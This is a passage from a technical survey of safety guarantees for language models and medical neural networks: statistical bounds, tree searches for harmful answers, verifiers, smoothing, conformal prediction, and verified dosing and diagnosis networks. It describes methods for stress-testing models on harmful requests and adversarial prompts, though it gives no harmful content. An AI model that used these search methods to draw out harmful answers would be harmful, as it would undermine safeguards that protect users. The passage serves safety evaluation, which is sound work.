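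The method also works when some answers are harmful. With one harmful answer in 1,000, the 99% confidence limits on the rate of harmful answers are about 0.0005% and 0.74%. The hospital has to fix n in advance, because sampling until the limit looks good invalidates the 99% confidence level.

The test must also use the same settings as the deployed system. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens). They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a limit computed at 0.7 would not apply to a system that runs at 1.0.

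### Searching the tree of possible answers

When harm is rare, random sampling finds few harmful answers, so Nazeri and colleagues search for them deliberately. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds one token and is labeled with the probability the model assigns to that token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The tree has far too many complete paths to visit them all.

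An oracle labels partial answers as harmful or harmless. Suppose the model begins with token A with probability 0.01 and then continues with token B with probability 0.2, and the oracle labels "A B" harmful. This branch contributes 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the probability of harm. Other harmful branches can only add to the total, since no answer lies on two separate branches and no probability is negative. The sum over the harmful branches found so far is therefore a lower bound on the probability of harm, however the search chose them. Unlike a Clopper–Pearson limit, this bound doesn't depend on a random sample, so it needs no confidence level.

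The argument requires that a harmful text stay harmful whatever follows. This is true of a forbidden word but not of an omission, because a summary that hasn't yet mentioned an allergy may mention it in the next sentence. The oracle could therefore check for omissions only once the summary is complete.

To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues record the vectors that the model computes inside its layers for 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. The difference between the two groups' average vectors gives a direction associated with harm. The search scores each partial answer by combining its probability with how closely its vectors point in that direction, then extends the answer with the highest score. Half the budget goes to this search and half to completing the most promising answers with their likeliest tokens. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less harm and the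 bound is lower but still valid.

The evaluation consisted of seven experiments on three open models, each with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1.0, with each token drawn from the model's ten most likely. The limits obtained by sampling hold with 95% confidence.

| Request | Model | Limits from sampling | Lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|---|
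| Explosive, peaceful use | Phi-4 | 0 to 26.4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 6.4% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Wi-Fi hacking | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 9.2% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wi-Fi hacking | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Bank robbery | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 10.2% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Bank robbery | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

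The sampling limits are wide because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few dozen answers. In the five rows where no sampled answer was harmful, the search still produced harmful answers, which developers can use to retrain the model. In the other two rows, the lower limit from sampling was more than five million times higher than the one from the search. The search results also depend heavily on the settings. In the third row, letting the model choose among 20 tokens instead of ten raised the bound from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷.

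A lower bound on the rate of harmful answers can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If a hospital tolerates at most one harmful answer in a million, a lower bound of one in 100,000 shows that the model fails that standard. A lower bound of 10⁻¹⁷ doesn't show that the model meets it, because the true rate could still be 6%. None of the search's bounds in the table exceeds one in a million, so they can't determine whether a model meets the hospital's standard.

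The word lists used as oracles in most of the experiments also mislabel some answers. For the Wi-Fi request, the oracle labels an answer harmful if it names any of three tools, one of which is Scapy, an ordinary program for analysing network traffic. One answer labelled harmful includes a warning that hacking without consent is illegal and unethical, then lists Scapy among packages for network-related tasks. The bound is correct for the probability that an answer names one of the tools, which may be higher than the probability that it is harmful.

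### Bounds from both sides

To compute an upper bound as well, a tool must track the unexplored probability. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, explore a trimmed version of the tree. At each step their tool, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.8, or until it has k tokens, and groups the rest into a single "rest" state. A standard model checker then computes the exact probability of an event in the trimmed tree. The user states the event in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express statements such as "the text eventually contains more male than female terms".

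For Mistral-7B and the opening "The player won because", the probability of more male than female terms within five tokens was 3.65%, against 0.30% for more female than male terms. The first calculation involved 255,085 states and took about 13 hours. The result is exact only for the trimmed tree, not for the model. If each step keeps only 80% of the probability, five steps may keep as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the event's true probability could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 70%.

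The verifier in *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) divides the total probability among answers that violate the property, answers that satisfy it, and unfinished answers. If these have 4%, 70% and 26% of the probability at some point, the chance of a violation is at least 4% and at most 30%. The verifier always extends the most likely unfinished answer, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves every text above a given probability in fewer runs of the model. Both bounds are certain, so unlike the search by Nazeri and colleagues, this method can show that a model is safe on a prompt.

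They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if the bounds proved a violation probability above 10%, safe if they proved one of at most 10%, and open otherwise:

| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
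| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, the method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget. But that sampling method only adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it draws, and doesn't use Clopper–Pearson limits. The budget of 2,500 runs is enough for about 78 answers of 32 tokens, and 16 violations among 78 answers are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 10%. Ordinary sampling would therefore probably have identified many of the same risky prompts, though not with certainty.

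Length is a more serious limitation for the summariser. The answers in these experiments had at most 32 tokens. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely answer has a probability of 3.4% at 32 tokens but only about 10⁻²³ at 500 tokens. The probabilities of any feasible number of page-long summaries would then add up to a negligible share of the total probability. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows very rapidly with length. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Clopper–Pearson limits don't need these probabilities, and the number of samples they require doesn't depend on the length of the answers.

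### From one prompt to a family of prompts

A hospital's summariser receives a different record each time, so a guarantee for one prompt is of little use. The usual solution is to draw the prompts at random as well, run the model once on each, and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the results. This gives a confidence bound on the failure rate over the whole distribution of prompts.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for defining such distributions. One medical example uses PrimeKG, a database of about 17,000 diseases and 4 million relations between medical concepts. The program picks a random drug, a disease that the drug treats and another for which it is unsuitable. It then fills in a template such as "Which drug treats {disease 1} and is contraindicated for {disease 2}?", and adds a long context and several possible answers. Since the database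 contains the right answer, a simple text comparison can serve as the oracle. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh) applies this kind of certificate to precision medicine and shows that natural noise in the prompts exposed weaknesses in leading models.

Such a certificate covers questions generated from the template, which may have little in common with those that clinicians ask. Another experiment by Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, on driving, shows how much a change of conditions can matter. They showed Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images as input, 200 simulated scenes in which a right turn was possible and asked whether it was. At 95% confidence, the model's accuracy was between 78% and 88% in clear weather and between 3% and 10% in heavy rain. Both intervals are valid, but the first greatly overstates the model's accuracy in heavy rain.

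The bounds of Wadhwa and colleagues can also be used to build such certificates. They drew 300 prompts at random from a distribution of requests for private email addresses, each combined with an adversarial instruction, and counted those that their verifier proved risky. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the distribution is risky for each of the five models. Because the result for each prompt is certain, the only statistical uncertainty comes from generalizing from the sample to the distribution.

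### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority vote, which protects the decision against small changes to the input. Suppose the ward's message filter makes copies of a message in which each word stays visible with probability 10%, and it classifies at least 75% of the copies as medical. If someone replaces two words of the message, this affects a copy only if at least one of those words is visible, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The filter will therefore still classify at least 75% − 19% = 56% of the copies as medical, so the majority vote can't change.

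This argument works for any classifier because it doesn't depend on the classifier's internals. But it can only guarantee the result against a few replaced words. With seven, the affected share rises to 52%, so even a unanimous vote could change. If the filter shows half of the words instead of a tenth, it can classify the copies more accurately, but a single replaced word then affects half of them. The version described here covers only replaced words, not added or missing ones.

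Nobody can compute the vote over all possible copies, so the 75% in the example would have to be a Clopper–Pearson lower limit from a sample. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million altered copies for each of 50 harmful prompts, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. Its 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately, so the chance that at least one of 50 such guarantees is wrong could be as high as 40%.

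The filter computes the guarantee separately for each message, so on the ward it doesn't depend on whether a patient resembles earlier ones. Like any robustness guarantee, it shows only that the decision is stable, and the decision could still be wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to attach a margin of error to a new prediction. Suppose the benefits office has 99 old files for which officials have established the claimant's monthly income. It runs the fact extractor on each file, measures how far the result is from the true income, and sorts the errors by size. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 40. If the new file comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list. The error is therefore no larger than 40 with a probability of at least 90%. An extracted income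 of 1,100 becomes a range from 1,060 to 1,140, which is below the limit of 1,200. If the range included the limit, the office could send the file to an official.

The method requires no knowledge of the model, but the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in the law or in the claim form can break this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average across claimants. If 5% of claimants are self-employed, the range could be wrong for every self-employed claimant while the overall success rate stays above 90%.

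A related use is to decide when a model may answer alone and when it should defer to someone else. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) prompts models to state their confidence, then uses Clopper–Pearson limits to find a confidence threshold above which the error rate stays below a chosen maximum. Only three combinations of model and question set received a certified threshold with a maximum of 20%, and none did with a maximum of 10%.

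The same work shows that error rates can exceed the chosen maximum when the cases change. It set thresholds on ARC, a collection of school science questions, and applied them to TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Without further calibration, all five models exceeded the 20% maximum, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B answered 96% of the questions on its own and got about half of those answers wrong.

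### CERTA: when a smaller clinical model may stand in for a larger one

Lazem and Teahan apply this kind of guarantee to medical text in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026). Hospitals may want to run language models on their own computers, but a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 146 gigabytes of memory at its original precision. Storing each weight in four bits reduces this to 43 gigabytes but may change some decisions. Their method, CERTA, determines which cases can be left to the compressed model and which should go to the original.

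The decision is whether to accept or reject a statement that another model extracted from a patient's history, such as a named disease or an answer to a question. Lazem and Teahan used 2,500 decisions about 2,484 patients from PMC-Patients, a public collection of summaries from published case reports. They divided the patients between calibration and testing and compared eleven models with their compressed versions.

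The compressed model computes one score for "accept" and another for "reject". The margin is the difference between these scores and indicates how clear the decision is. CERTA tries 50 margin thresholds. For each, it counts how often the two versions disagree on the calibration cases above the threshold and computes a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the disagreement rate. It then picks the lowest threshold whose limit is below the target, for example 5%. Because testing 50 thresholds gives 50 chances of a lucky result, each test gets a fiftieth of the total allowed error probability.

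At a 5% target, the compressed versions could decide between 82% and 100% of the test cases alone, depending on the model. Disagreement on these cases never exceeded 3.9%. Most of the published percentages are estimates, because the analysis behind them uses the same cases to choose the candidate thresholds and to test them. The formal guarantee, at 90% confidence, applies to a stricter version that uses separate cases for the two steps and at most one decision per patient. This version gave similar results with slightly more computation.

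A low overall disagreement rate can hide a high rate for one type of decision. The original OpenBioLLM-70B disagreed with 17.4% of the compressed version's rejections above the threshold, but rejections were so rare that they hardly affected the average. Lazem and Teahan therefore recommend separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting statements, which requires enough examples of each. With the error allowance divided among 50 thresholds and two types of decision, each type needs at least 135 calibration cases to meet the 5% target, even with no disagreements. Three models didn't qualify for rejections and had to refer every one to the original.

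CERTA guarantees agreement with the original model, not clinical correctness. If the original is wrong in 8% of the cases that the compressed model decides, and the two disagree in at most 5%, the compressed model could be wrong in up to 13% and the certificate would still be valid. No clinician reviewed the 2,500 decisions, but Lazem and Teahan tested the compressed models on two sets of medical texts in which people had marked disease names. The F1 score, which combines missed and wrongly marked names on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.045 on average, but OpenBioLLM-70B's score fell by 0.132 on one set. The number of decisions CERTA certified for a model was only weakly related to how well the compressed version kept its score.

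The sample also differs from a hospital's daily work. Half of the cases were built to be accepted and half to be rejected, and published case reports often describe unusual patients. When Lazem and Teahan changed the proportion of accepted and rejected cases, the rate could exceed its target with the single threshold but stayed within it with the separate thresholds. This result covers only a change in that proportion, so a hospital whose notes use different abbreviations or describe different illnesses would have to calibrate again on its own records.

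### Different patients and mistaken oracles

The guarantees respond differently when new cases don't resemble the sample and when the oracle labels answers wrongly:

| Guarantee | New cases differ from the sample | The oracle makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson limits for one prompt | don't apply to other prompts | missed harm can make the upper limit too low |
| Lower bound from a tree search | still valid for its prompt | false alarms can make it too high |
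| Bounds from both sides | still valid for their prompt | either bound can be wrong |
| Limits for a family of prompts | may fail | either limit can be wrong |
| Randomised smoothing | still valid, within the allowed changes | the vote can be stable but wrong |
| Conformal prediction | may fail | wrong past answers give the wrong margin |
| CERTA | may fail | there is no clinical oracle, so the original model's errors remain |

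A modest change in the patients can greatly raise the limit on the failure rate. Suppose the hospital draws 1,000 records at random, finds no failures in their summaries and obtains a limit of 0.53%. It then opens a children's ward, which supplies 10% of its records. The sample contains no children, so it cannot rule out that the summariser fails on all of their records. The limit on the overall failure rate rises to 0.9 × 0.53% + 10%, or about 10.5%. The hospital needs a new sample from the children's ward to lower it.

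Measuring an oracle's errors makes them easier to correct for. Suppose the oracle recognises at least 80% of the summaries that contain a harmful error. If it flags at most 0.53% of all summaries, the true rate of harmful errors is at most 0.53% / 0.8, or about 0.66%. The Clopper–Pearson formula can also supply the 80%. If an oracle catches all of 24 randomly chosen harmful summaries, its miss rate is below 20% at 99% confidence. Each of the two bounds has a 1% chance of being wrong, and these chances add up, so the combined result has 98% confidence. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same formula to limit how many malicious inputs a language-model judge lets through.

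This correction requires a reliable set of harmful summaries, but clinicians may disagree about which summaries have harmful omissions. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the two clinicians agreed on only about half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed. A hospital that counts an omission when either clinician objects would therefore record about twice as many failures as one that requires both to object, and more samples would not remove that difference.

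## Case studies of medical networks

Vancomycert, a case study by Sirman and colleagues, proves that a neural network for dosing vancomycin never pushes the drug's concentration above a limit. They cite a study in which vancomycin damaged the kidneys of 31.7% of patients and high concentrations predicted death. Marabou, a complete verifier, proves a limit on each single dose. A mathematical proof written by people and checked by the program Rocq extends the result to any number of doses.

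### The dosing network and the drug model

The network has five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and about 9,000 weights and biases. Sirman and colleagues trained it on about 2,400 examples from 50 simulated patients, each followed for 24 days with a decision every 12 hours. In the simulation, the infection raises the temperature and the white cell count, and the drug lowers both. A hand-written rule chooses the doses, so the network learned to imitate that rule rather than the decisions of doctors.

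The drug model treats the body as one well-mixed container. A swallowed dose passes into the blood at a rate proportional to the amount not yet absorbed, and the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. Let D be the dose, V the volume of the container, k_a the absorption rate and k_e the elimination rate. After t hours, the dose contributes the concentration

C(D, t) = D · k_a / (V · (k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t))

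This contribution peaks at t = ln(k_a/k_e) / (k_a − k_e) and then falls. Suppose k_a is 1 per hour, k_e is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. The peak comes after about 2.56 hours, when the formula gives 0.774 · D/V. At that point, 22.6% of the dose has either not yet reached the blood or already left it.

Now suppose the limit is 20 mg/L and the patient stands at 12 mg/L. The dose may add at most 8 mg/L, so

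D ≤ 8 · 50 / 0.774 ≈ 517 mg

This is the dose property from the hospital example, with κ = 0.774/50. The property is cautious because it adds the new peak to the full 12 mg/L, although some of the old drug leaves the body before the new dose peaks. In the model, a 517 mg dose would actually take this patient to about 17.7 mg/L.

### How Marabou checks the dose

Marabou handles only linear constraints. The drug model contains exponentials, but once k_a, k_e and V have fixed values, κ is just a number and the property is linear in the concentration and the dose. Sirman and colleagues write the property in Vehicle, a specification language for neural networks. Vehicle translates this specification into queries for Marabou and a statement for Rocq, so both programs work on the same property. It also lets the user state the property in degrees and years, although the network takes rescaled inputs.

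Vehicle can't represent e^(−0.256) exactly, so the user supplies one number slightly above it and one slightly below. The proof is sound only if the chosen numbers overestimate the peak. The paper's main text gets this backwards, stating that k_a / (k_a − k_e) is negative when k_e is smaller than k_a. It is positive in that case; for example, it is 1.11 when k_a is 1 and k_e is 0.1.

With bounds rounded to two decimals, the correct choice gives a peak factor of 0.789 and a maximum dose of 507 mg. The choice in the main text gives 0.767 and 522 mg, a dose that would add 8.08 mg/L, more than the 8 mg/L allowed. The full specification in the paper's appendix has the cases the right way round, so the error probably didn't affect the proof.

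The appendix also shows that Marabou proves a slightly different property from the one the paper first states. A counterexample to "at most 20 mg/L" is a concentration strictly above 20, and Marabou can't handle strict inequalities. Sirman and colleagues therefore prove that the concentration stays strictly below the limit. No network can guarantee this for a patient who is already at the limit, so they treat the top 1% of the range separately. In the example, this is the range from 19.8 to 20 mg/L, where the network must propose less than a tiny amount ε, which counts as zero.

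That last convention matters because the exported network always outputs a positive dose. At exactly 20 mg/L, any positive dose breaks the original property, so the property holds only if the pump ignores doses below ε. If ε were 1 mg and the pump gave that dose anyway, the concentration would rise by at most 0.0155 mg/L. The rise is negligible for the patient, but an engineer who installs the pump needs to know about this convention.

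### From one dose to any number

Rocq checks the induction from one dose to the next. If the interval between doses is at least the time to the peak, all earlier doses have peaked by the time the next one is due, and their contributions can only fall. In the example, the interval is 12 hours and the peak comes after 2.56 hours, so this condition holds. The new dose adds at most the difference between the remaining concentration and the limit, so the concentration stays within the limit until the following dose.

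However, the theorem's total concentration includes only the contributions of doses given since treatment began. It omits any drug already in the blood at that point, although that drug affects the size of the first dose.

The patient who starts at 12 mg/L and receives 517 mg has about 7.1 mg/L left after 12 hours, 3.6 from the initial drug and 3.5 from the first dose. The theorem's total includes only the 3.5, and the network in the theorem uses that total to choose the second dose. The property then allows a second dose of up to 1,068 mg. That dose would keep the theorem's total within 20 mg/L, but the patient's real concentration would reach about 22 mg/L.

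On a ward, the network would receive the measured concentration of 7.1 mg/L, and the property would then limit the second dose to about 835 mg. The property that Marabou checks is therefore strong enough, and the fix is to add the term c · e^(−k_e·t) for an initial concentration c. The induction still works because this term also only decreases. The fix would not cover a patient who swallowed a dose shortly before treatment began, since that dose would still be raising the concentration.

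### Where the patient may differ from the model

The drug model assumes that patients swallow vancomycin. But the gut absorbs very little of it, so hospitals give it intravenously for infections in the blood or the organs. The drug then reaches the blood sooner and peaks at a higher concentration than the model predicts.

A patient's volume may also differ from the one in the proof. The simulation adjusts V to each patient's age and weight, but Sirman and colleagues couldn't do the same in the property without making it non-linear. One run of Marabou therefore covers everyone from 50 to 100 kg with a single value of V. The table shows what happens to the patient at 12 mg/L who receives 517 mg, if only one assumption changes at a time:

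| Circumstances | Highest concentration |
|---|---|
| as in the drug model | 17.7 mg/L |
| infusion into a vein over one hour | 20.7 mg/L |
| volume of 35 litres instead of 50 | 21.0 mg/L |
| rapid injection into a vein | 22.3 mg/L |

The built-in caution offsets only part of each error. A hospital could avoid the error from the route of administration by replacing the factor 0.774 with 1, because no dose D can raise the concentration by more than D/V, however it enters the body and however slowly the kidneys remove it. The maximum dose would then fall from 517 to 400 mg. For the volume V, the hospital could use the smallest value it expects or run Marabou again for each patient. These repairs all keep the property linear, so they need no new kind of verifier. Sirman and colleagues also suggest that their method suits any oral drug, and their model would fit such a drug better than the one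 they studied, which is not taken by mouth.

Since the property has no lower limit on the dose, a hospital could add a second property, for example that the concentration is still at least 10 mg/L when the next dose is due. With the illustrative rates, no network could have both properties, because even the largest dose that the upper limit allows leaves at most 8.6 mg/L after 12 hours. With a dose every eight hours, a network could have both. By writing the two properties down, the hospital could find such a conflict before anyone trained a network.

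### Trusting the verifier's answer

Rocq checks every step of the argument except Marabou's result. Vehicle passes that result to Rocq as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. If a bug in Marabou or in the translation produced a false result, Rocq would still accept the theorem. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to replace the axiom with a certificate that Rocq can check, like the one for the network with two ReLUs.

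Some certifiers, which are functions that test whether a small change to the input could alter a neural network's answer, have had serious errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that an attacker could exploit earlier certifiers to obtain false guarantees. Some of these certifiers use power iteration, which estimates how much a layer can magnify a change. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early may underestimate the effect of a change. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the code meets its specification.

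### Insulin for a range of patients

An artificial pancreas measures a patient's glucose and controls an insulin pump. Low and high glucose are both dangerous, so a useful guarantee needs a lower and an upper limit. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) proves such a guarantee for every patient whose parameters lie in a stated set, without fitting the model to the individual. By contrast, each run of Marabou in the vancomycin proof needs one fixed set of rates and one volume.

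The controller is a formula, not a neural network. The pump changes the level of insulin in the blood, which changes how insulin acts in the tissues, and that changes the glucose level. The pump can add insulin but can't remove it, so the controller has to act before glucose gets close to the lower limit. The proof allows for the largest meal in a stated range, errors in estimating the patient's state, and the limits of the pump. It also includes conditions that show when the guarantee can be achieved.

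The method has been tested only in simulations, on a standard model of glucose and insulin and on a more detailed simulator with 13 variables. A neural network might adapt better to an individual patient, but the formula makes the proof much easier because its designers built the limits into it. A system could also combine the two, with a network that proposes doses and a formula, known as a shield, that replaces unsafe ones.

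### Checking a sepsis treatment policy

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a network that chooses treatments for sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can destroy organs. The tool, COOL-MC, uses a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities of events in a finite model.

The model is ICU-Sepsis, an existing benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. It groups patients into 716 typical conditions, each described by 47 measurements, and adds one starting state. Every four hours, the network picks one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A table estimated from the records gives the probabilities of each next condition, survival and death.

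A small example from the paper shows the calculation. In condition 0, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to condition 1 with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to condition 1 with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. A patient in condition 1 survives with probability 0.8. Treatment A therefore gives a survival probability of

0.3 + 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.86

and treatment B gives 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.32. The model checker does the same for the full table, and can find the best and worst possible policies as well as evaluate a given one.

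In ICU-Sepsis, the best policy achieves a survival probability of 87.51% and the worst 63.3%. Under every policy, at least 44.28% of patients reach severe organ dysfunction, defined as the worst quarter of a standard score. These limits help developers detect errors, because a reported survival rate of 95% in this model would have to be a mistake.

Gross first trained the network to imitate the best policy, then let it learn by trial and error while a shield replaced any treatment that was not optimal. The final network also achieves 87.51%, the highest value possible in the model. It prescribes no treatment in 32.4% of the states and maximum fluids without vasopressors in 20.4%.

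COOL-MC also measured how much the network depends on each of its inputs. In 93.4% of the states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the condition of the patient's organs. The survival probability alone did not reveal this, because it was already perfect. Such a strategy could fail in patients who differ from the 716 typical ones.

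The network has four layers of 512 units, far more than the vancomycin network, but its size was no obstacle because the model has only 717 states and COOL-MC could run the network on each of them. The result doesn't cover inputs between those states. A real patient's blood pressure will rarely equal a group's average, and the network may choose a different treatment for a slightly different value. A verifier such as Marabou could test whether the choice stays the same in a region around each typical condition.

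The probabilities are also exact only for the model. Gross notes that the records date from 2001 to 2012, that grouping patients loses clinical detail, and that the benchmark's makers warn against using it to guide medical practice. The table is probably least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave, and an optimal policy may select those treatments if their estimated results happen to look good.

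### Detecting seizures and irregular heartbeats

*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports that imperceptible changes to electrocardiogram recordings made a network assign the wrong heart rhythm. Such inputs were not rare. Adding a little noise to one recording and smoothing the result produced 1,000 different examples. The paper suggests mathematical proofs of robustness as a defence.

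Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, attempted such proofs for ECGs and for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. They trained a separate network on each patient's recordings. Fourteen networks distinguish normal from irregular heartbeats, and 23 detect epileptic seizures. The heartbeat networks take 320 numbers as input, and the seizure networks take 2,048.

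Verifiers could prove little about these networks at first, so Baninajjar and colleagues changed the networks after training. They set as many weights as possible to zero, which tightens the verifier's bounds. For example, if x, y and z can each change by 0.1, the sum 3x − 2y + z can change by 0.6, but 3x alone can change by only 0.3. For each layer in turn, their method solves a linear program that minimizes the total size of the weights while keeping the class of every example in a validation set unchanged.

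| | Seizures (EEG) | Heartbeats (ECG) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, one per patient | 23 | 14 |
| Accuracy before the change | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy after the change | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Largest change to each input | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Gain in proved cases, ERAN | up to 9 times | up to 34 times |
| Gain in proved cases, SafeDeep | up to 24 times | up to 30 times |

ERAN and SafeDeep are both incomplete verifiers. The gains sound larger than they are because the largest ones come from settings in which the verifier could prove almost none of the cases for the original network. A verifier can prove at most 100% of cases, so a 34-fold gain is possible only if it could prove at most 3% before.

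Some of the improvement may come from the changed networks being more robust, not just easier to verify. Baninajjar and colleagues tested this with Marabou on a small network for handwritten digits. For 269 of 1,800 pairs of an image and a wrong digit, Marabou found a counterexample for the original network and a proof for the changed one, and the reverse never happened. They did not run this comparison on the medical networks, which are probably too large. On larger digit networks, more than 75% of cases timed out.

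For seizures, obtaining the proofs lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, even though the method preserves every answer on the validation set. These sets average only about 50 examples per patient, so they constrain the weights loosely. Accuracy also counts a missed seizure and a false alarm equally, although a missed seizure can be fatal. A hospital would need to know which kind of error increased before accepting lower accuracy in return for proofs.

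### X-rays and other medical images

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for instance as lung or background. A 512-by-512 X-ray has 262,144 labels, each with its own robustness property, and worst-case proofs are rarely feasible at this size. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the verifier NNV that offers a probabilistic alternative. The paper names lung X-rays as one use of this method and credits the X-ray results to two 2025 papers by Hashemi and colleagues. Its own experiments with the method use a network that finds objects in ordinary photographs.

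The method draws random changes to an image from an allowed range and runs the network on each. It then fits a simpler model to the results and uses conformal prediction to measure how wrong the simpler model can be. This gives a set that should contain the network's output. For the object detector, Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 samples per property to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.9% of random changes lead to an output inside the set.

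The number 9,230 follows from a short calculation if the margin of error is the second-largest error in the sample. This margin is too small only if at most one of the samples falls among the worst 0.1% of changes. The probability of that is

0.999^9230 + 9230 · 0.001 · 0.999^9229 ≈ 0.1%

which is the permitted doubt. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number would do for an X-ray network of any size. All three properties that they tested held, and each took about two minutes.

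These guarantees suit random disturbances such as sensor noise better than deliberate attacks. Suppose an attack works only if 50 particular pixels all become brighter. If a random change brightens each pixel independently with probability one half, only about one change in 10¹⁵ brightens all 50, so the guarantee can hold even though the attack succeeds.

NNV3 also offers worst-case proofs for scans with many slices. Tumlin and colleagues tested this feature on ten short videos of handwritten digits, each with four frames. They proved robustness for seven of the ten when every pixel could change by up to 3/255, and the average time was about 36 seconds. A scan with hundreds of slices would need far more memory, because memory use grows with both the number of frames and their size.

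Even a worst-case proof for an X-ray would not show that the diagnosis is right, because a network that classifies every X-ray as healthy is perfectly robust. The changes covered by such proofs also differ greatly from those that occur in hospitals. A different machine, a longer exposure or a patient who turns slightly can alter many pixels by much more than 3/255, which puts the new image outside the verified set.

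Robustness can also be the wrong property to prove. Suppose a faint tumour brightens a few hundred pixels of an X-ray by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 0.05. The proof also covers the same X-ray without the tumour, so the network gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one of them. To avoid this, developers would have to allow only changes smaller than any sign of disease, and they would need radiologists to say how faint those signs can be.

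Published success rates are also a poor guide to what a hospital would get if it trained a similar network itself. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports results for ten networks trained on handwritten digits that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All ten were about 99.4% accurate. At one size of pixel change, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points. For ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

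Le and Cao mention a medical imaging study among those that report no such uncertainty. A proof concerns one particular network, whatever random numbers produced it, so this omission doesn't invalidate any proof. But if a hospital retrains its network on new X-rays, it has to verify the new version, and far fewer of the proofs may succeed.

In none of these studies did the system influence a patient's treatment:

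| System | Property | Data | Patient involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin network, Sirman and colleagues | the concentration never exceeds a limit | 50 simulated patients | no |
| Insulin formula, *Glycemic Safety Tube* | glucose stays between two limits | two simulators | no |
| Sepsis network, Gross | exact survival probability in a finite model | about 17,000 patient records | past records only |
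| Seizure networks, Baninajjar and colleagues | small changes don't alter the class | EEGs of 23 patients | recordings only |
| Heartbeat networks, Baninajjar and colleagues | small changes don't alter the class | ECGs of 14 patients | recordings only |
| Lung segmentation, named by Tumlin and colleagues | most random changes keep the output in a computed set | collections of X-rays | images only |

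## Fairness proofs for networks that score people

The benefits office's nationality rule is easier to state than most legal requirements because nobody has to define a correct risk score. Researchers call the general property individual fairness: two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as nationality, race or sex, must get the same decision. If s is the protected attribute and x is everything else the network reads, the property is

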